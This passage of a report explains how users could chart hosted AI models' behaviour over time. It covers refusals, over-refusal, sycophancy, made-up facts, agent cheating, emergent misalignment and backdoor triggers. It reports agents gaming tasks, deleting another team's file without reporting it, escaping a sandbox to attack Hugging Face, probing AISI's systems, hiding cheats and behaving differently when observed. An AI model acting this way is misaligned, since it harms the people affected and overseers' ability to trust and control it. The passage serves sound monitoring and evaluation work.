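A round can still miss an active fault if the prompts don't reach the faulty part of the system. Prompts sent through the API would have missed both the Grok and the Claude Code faults.

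The director of UK NEQAS's blood-testing centre told Pathology in Practice that four rounds a year would not be enough to challenge users in some specialist areas or to monitor improvement. For AI models, weekly rounds with results the next day are realistic, because prompts don't have to be shipped and can't spoil. These rounds would complement daily control runs, which a single user can do alone and which are better at catching brief faults.

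### Cost, permission and recognised prompts

If 100 users each ran 200 prompts a week, the scheme would collect about a million responses a year. At half a cent each, they would cost about $5,200 a year, or $52 per user. Most of the scheme's budget would go on people to write prompts, check the scoring and follow up odd results.

US law requires laboratories to enrol in proficiency testing, so organisers have a steady supply of participants. Users of hosted models have no comparable obligation, and those who don't contribute could still benefit from any published results. Large customers have the strongest reason to pay, since they could share the cost of checks that each would otherwise run alone. Money from providers would be easier to raise but would give them influence over what the scheme tests. The scheme could be set up as a charity, like UK NEQAS.

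Permission may be harder to get than funding, because many developers' terms could be read as restricting benchmarking. Spreading the work over many accounts does not remove the risk of breaching them, so the organiser should ask for written permission. The provider would then know that the scheme exists, but it would not need to know which accounts take part or when the next round is.

The organiser can keep prompts secret until a round begins by sending users an encrypted file in advance and releasing the key at the start. It can also publish a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who later receives the prompts can recalculate the hash and confirm that the organiser did not change them after seeing the results.

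Once the round begins, the provider receives the prompts and might recognise them. A hundred accounts that send the same 200 prompts on one day would be easy to spot. The organiser can give each user a separate random draw from the pool and ask them to mix the prompts with their ordinary requests throughout the day. With the pool in the earlier example, separate draws would raise the SD of one user's refusal rate from 1.6 to 2.1 points. The organiser could recover the lost precision by sending each user about 360 prompts instead of 200, though this would use up the secret pool faster.

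## Which alignment-relevant behaviours can be tracked

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Many behaviours are relevant to alignment, but only some are suitable for tracking on a control chart.

A behaviour suitable for tracking has a repeatable score, meaning that an unchanged model gets about the same result in every run. Its usual rate should be well away from 0 and 100%, unless the user can do enough runs to make up for a rate near either end. Each run should cost little enough to repeat every day or week, and the score should have some link to what happens in real use. Nobody has shown such a link for Harada's hardness ratings, for example.

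### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. Two of the tests measure how well models resist requests for help with chemical or biological weapons when the requests are written as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On the chemical test, the chance that a single attempt succeeded was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological test it was 2.9% and 6.2%.

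Jailbreaks are hard to use as control prompts because providers can train their models to resist known attacks, so a fixed set may gradually stop working. A provider might also suspend an account that asked for help with weapons every day. Gray Swan collects fresh attacks through public competitions, but each new set needs a new baseline. In its November 2026 competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on the attackers' skill as well as the model.

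Most users would do better to test refusals with borderline requests from their own field, and software can score the responses without an LLM judge. Wiese found refusal rates of 5% to 12% on safety prompts by searching the responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and had a person check the results each week. The search always gives the same text the same score, but a model that began to refuse in different words would appear to refuse less often.

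Wiese also sorted the replies to 20 policy-sensitive questions into refusals, answers and ambiguous replies. The reported consistency across weeks ranged from 75% to 91%. Each question accounts for 5 percentage points, so the difference between the lowest and highest figures is about three questions.

A model can also refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, because of the word "kill". Over-refusal is one of the easiest behaviours to chart, because the prompts are safe to send and the user can choose ones that the model refuses about half the time. Refusal rates can change a lot, as they did for opinion questions between two versions of GPT-4 in 2023.

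The two kinds of refusal need separate charts. Together they show whether a model has become more cautious or has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures how well the model separates them by

*D* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

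where *z* converts a share into SDs of a normal distribution, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is 1.64. Some invented figures illustrate the difference:

| Situation | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| More cautious | 98% | 12% | 3.2 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 90% | 12% | 2.5 |

The chart for harmless requests looks the same in the last two rows. Only the chart for harmful ones tells them apart.

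### Sycophancy and made-up facts

Behaviours that depend on the content of an answer are harder to score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a panel covering eight of them, including sycophancy, hallucination (made-up facts) and deception. The panel has 3,202 items from established benchmarks, about 400 per behaviour.

Two LLM judges score each response from 0, the strongest form of the bad behaviour, to 100. The software averages all the scores a judge could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one it wrote. If a judge gives 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 40, the result is 28. A score below 30 counts as misaligned.

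A small change in the judge can therefore alter the measured rate. If a tenth of the judge's probability in this example moved from 20 to 40, the score would rise to 30 and the response would no longer count. One of the two judges is an open-weight model, which a user could freeze. The other, GPT-4.1 mini, is itself a hosted model, so it needs the checks for judge drift. Domingues and colleagues compared the judges with ratings from only one person.

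Wiese's study gives an idea of how far judges and people agree. The weekly Kendall's τ between the judge and the human raters was 0.38 to 0.52, which means they put 69% to 76% of pairs in the same order if there are no ties. The judge tended to favour responses according to their position in the comparison, and correcting for this every week raised τ to 0.59–0.68, or 80% to 84% of pairs.

Gray Swan reports a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is a convenient level for a control chart. With one response to each of 400 prompts, the binomial SD is 1.9 points, so a 3-SD limit would trigger an alarm above about 22.6%.

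A user can test for sycophancy without a judge by asking a multiple-choice question, objecting when the model answers correctly, and recording whether it changes its answer. This test covers only one form of sycophancy. A model that keeps its correct answers could still encourage impulsive actions, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

Made-up facts are easier to score because the user can compare the answer with a known one. Software can compare short answers, such as a date or a name, without a person checking them. To find confident errors, the user can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and count only wrong answers rated at least 80.

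EMERGE leaves refusals out when it calculates the hallucination rate, since a refusal contains no claim to check. The rate can therefore rise because a model refuses more questions, even if it makes up no more facts than before. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If it then refuses another 20 questions that it used to answer correctly, the rate rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%. A second chart for refusals would show the increase in refusals.

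User reports are only weak evidence of how a panel's results relate to real use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 328 of which an LLM classifier labelled as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they probably understate sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain. They show that sycophancy reaches users, but they don't provide a rate to compare with the rate a panel measures.

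### Political slant and users in distress

Charting political slant doesn't require a judge if the model answers with numbers. The scores in Vasilyev's study were repeatable enough to reveal changes lasting only a few days.

To track political slant in free text, a user can send mirrored requests, such as one for a speech supporting a tax and one for a speech opposing it. Software can compare how often the model refuses each request and how long its speeches are. A judge is needed only to compare quality and tone, but its own slant could affect those results. There is no agreed neutral point, so a chart can show that a model has moved left or right but not whether it started in the middle.

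Responses to users in distress matter more and are harder to track. Software can check whether a reply mentions a crisis line or emergency services, but a judge or a clinician has to decide whether it is kind or encourages a delusion. A well-trained model should recommend help nearly every time a message states a plan for suicide outright, so a chart of that rate has little room to show improvement, and small declines are hard to see. Ambiguous messages are a more sensitive test. Clinicians could write them and agree in advance which replies are acceptable.

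Testing with a single message also misses much of the risk, which can build up over a long conversation. The input stays fixed if the model writes only the next reply in a stored conversation, but this cannot show how the model would have affected the earlier turns. The baseline depends so heavily on the chosen messages that every user has to measure their own.

### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It cheats, or "reward hacks", if it gets the result by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team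 was using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Gray Swan tests each model when it comes out, so the tracker provides baselines but does not show drift. The company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

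Software can detect some cheats from the traces they leave, such as an edited test file, but detecting others requires reading what the agent did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an LLM monitor that reads every step of an agent's work on hacking exercises. The monitor probably misses some cheats, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), reports these rates, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

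Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often did not mention the cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports more encouraging results across 13 models from four developers, whose reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would still miss more than a quarter of those episodes.

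Measured rates also depend heavily on the task's wording. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, although four models cheated more after a warning. A user who improved the wording of a control task could easily mistake the resulting shift in the rate for a change in the model.

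Success rates can mislead too. Under the ordinary prompt in that study, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a silent change made a model cheat more, a chart of tasks passed might show an improvement.

This behaviour is more closely linked to real use than most. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Faisal. The behaviour is hard to track mainly because a run with many steps costs far more than a single reply, and someone may have to read it.

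The table summarises how well each behaviour meets the requirements.

| Behaviour | Practical score | Need for an LLM judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Share refused, by phrase search | Low | Clear-cut requests give rates near 100% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Share refused, on borderline prompts | Low | The rate depends on the prompts chosen |
| Sycophancy | Share of answers changed after an objection | Low for this format, high for free text | The simple format misses flattery |
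| Confident made-up facts | Wrong answers given with high confidence | Low for short answers | Declined questions alter the rate |
| Cheating on agent tasks | Share of runs with a cheat | Low if cheats leave a trace, otherwise high | Expensive, and rare in the best models |
| Political slant | Numerical ratings or mirrored requests | Low for ratings, high for tone | News events, and no agreed neutral point |
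| Responses to users in distress | Whether the reply recommends suitable help | High for anything subtler | Long conversations are hard to reproduce |

How often a model refuses harmless requests is the best behaviour to track first, followed by how it answers short factual questions. Tracking cheating is worth the expense for a company that lets agents work unsupervised.

### Counting rare cheats

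Suppose a company runs 100 agent tasks a week on a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. A silent change then raises the rate to 4.1%, the level of Claude Fable 5.2. If the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* cheats in *n* runs at a rate *p* is

[*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the chances of zero, one and two cheats in 100 runs are 44.8%, 36.1% and 14.4%, which leaves a 4.7% chance of three or more. At a rate of 4.1%, those chances fall to 1.5%, 6.5% and 13.8%, and the chance of three or more rises to 78%.

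| Runs | Alarm at | False alarms at a rate of 0.8% | Detection at a rate of 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 or more | 19% | 92% |
| 100 | 3 or more | 4.7% | 78% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 0.9% | 59% |
| 200 | 5 or more | 2.3% | 92% |

With an alarm at three cheats, the company would get a false alarm about every 21 weeks and usually detect the change in the first or second week. Doubling the number of runs improves both figures. The usual 3-SD limit is 3.5 cheats, so the alarm would sound at four. The false alarm rate would then be 0.9%, more than six times the 0.13% expected above that limit under a normal distribution, because counts of rare events are so skewed.

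A CUSUM chart for yes-or-no results can use each run as it finishes. It keeps a running total that rises by ln(0.041/0.008), or 1.63, for each cheat and falls by 0.034 for each clean run, but never below zero. About 48 clean runs cancel one cheat, so two or three cheats close together raise the total quickly. The company can choose the alarm limit by simulation.

All these figures assume that the company knows the baseline rate, which takes many runs to establish. One cheat in 125 runs is a rate of 0.8%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from almost zero to 4.4%. A company with that baseline could not rule out that the true rate had been 4.1% all along.

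Cheats may also come mostly from a few scenarios. If one of 25 scenarios produces a cheat in 20% of attempts and the others never do, the average is still 0.8%. With four attempts at each scenario, three or more cheats occur only 2.7% of the time. The alarm is also less likely to catch a change confined to that scenario, since its four attempts can add at most four cheats. Recording which scenario each cheat came from takes no extra runs.

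For a behaviour that has never appeared, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after 100 runs with no cases, and about 1% after 300.

A published count of zero is also compatible with a nonzero rate. The US standards agency NIST searched logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, for solutions that agents had found online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. If a model tried each task once, finding no cases in 40 attempts would be compatible with a rate of about 7%. NIST searched for one kind of cheating, whereas Kouremetis counted others, such as reading the answer from the test's files.

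The first appearance of a behaviour after 300 clean runs deserves investigation, but it does not prove that the model has changed. If the rate had always been 1%, the next 100 runs would contain at least one case 63% of the time. The rule also holds only if the test runs resemble real use, and 300 repeats of one prompt provide little evidence about behaviour on other prompts.

### Side effects of narrow training

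Users rarely know how a provider has changed a model's training, and the change may affect unrelated behaviour. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence.

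Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code paired with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Neither set of models showed similar misbehaviour. The team suggests that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than the code itself.

Models trained on the insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. The main argument for a broad panel is that a user who charted only refusals could have missed the dangerous advice these models gave to people who asked innocent questions.

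Training data can cause misalignment even if a provider reading through it would find nothing suspicious. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper in *Nature*, reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could cause misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

EMERGE tests how well one overall score can replace a panel. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 altered models, and gave them Betley's original eight questions as well as the larger panel. The share of misaligned answers to the eight questions correlated strongly with the average change across the panel (rank correlation 0.84), but it did not reliably indicate which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores on the eight questions,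 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

That 0.20 is on a scale that allows for how far a behaviour still had room to worsen. If a behaviour's rate rises from *r* to *r*′, the change is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore gives 0.40, while a rise from 5% to 25% gives 0.21, although both rises are 20 percentage points. A control chart should show the raw rates, which are easier to interpret.

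The eight questions sometimes missed a change. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced 0% misaligned answers to these questions, yet the panel showed a rise of 0.18 in discrimination. A few broad questions could serve as a daily check, with the full panel run weekly to catch changes they miss.

Deception rose for every model in EMERGE, but the models already scored as deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before any harmful training. Rates that high suggest some items may capture ordinary errors or role-play as well as attempts to mislead.

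Later studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and reports that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. In their experiment, Ministral 3 14B changed most, with an average shift of 0.565, and Qwen 3.8 27B hardly changed (0.001). Qwen's small shift may reflect the training method more than the model, because the LoRA updates left part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so repeating the training could give a different ranking.

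Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early helps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that early stopping avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the gain on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had found that misalignment and performance on the intended task developed too closely together in Qwen2.5-Coder for early stopping to be a simple remedy.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that controlling for response length removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little extra training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a panel with only a few questions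 per behaviour could miss it by chance.

These experiments mostly used data chosen to cause harm, whereas a provider's update usually aims to improve the model. In EMERGE, models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no rise in misaligned behaviour. But Richter and colleagues found that toxicity rose after training on ordinary tasks. Narrow updates can have broad side effects, but nobody knows how often providers' updates have them.

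### Behaviours that a panel cannot reach

Some misbehaviour appears only in long or difficult work. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with near-zero cheating rates on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. One of AISI's exercises was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. A weekly panel of short, solvable tasks would probably never have produced that behaviour.

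An agent's behaviour can depend as much on the other agents present as on the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company that uses agents in teams therefore needs to test them in teams. It should also clear any shared files between control runs, because one cheat could affect all later results.

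Misalignment that appears only after a rare trigger is harder to track. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only if the user's message contained a particular word. A panel without that word would get normal answers no matter how many times the user ran it. Attempts to repair a model can also hide misalignment behind triggers, some of them harmless prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations did this, although they also reduced how often the triggers worked.

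A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that nobody is observing it. Models can often recognise tests, so a panel may measure only their behaviour under observation. A user cannot confirm that realistic prompts have removed this problem.

Even when a panel can measure a behaviour, a stable chart shows only that the measured behaviour has not changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs. If it kept cheating at that rate every week, its results would stay within their control limits and raise no alarm. Before starting the chart, the user has to decide whether the baseline is acceptable by comparing it with an outside standard, such as other models' results or a limit based on the harm each failure could cause.
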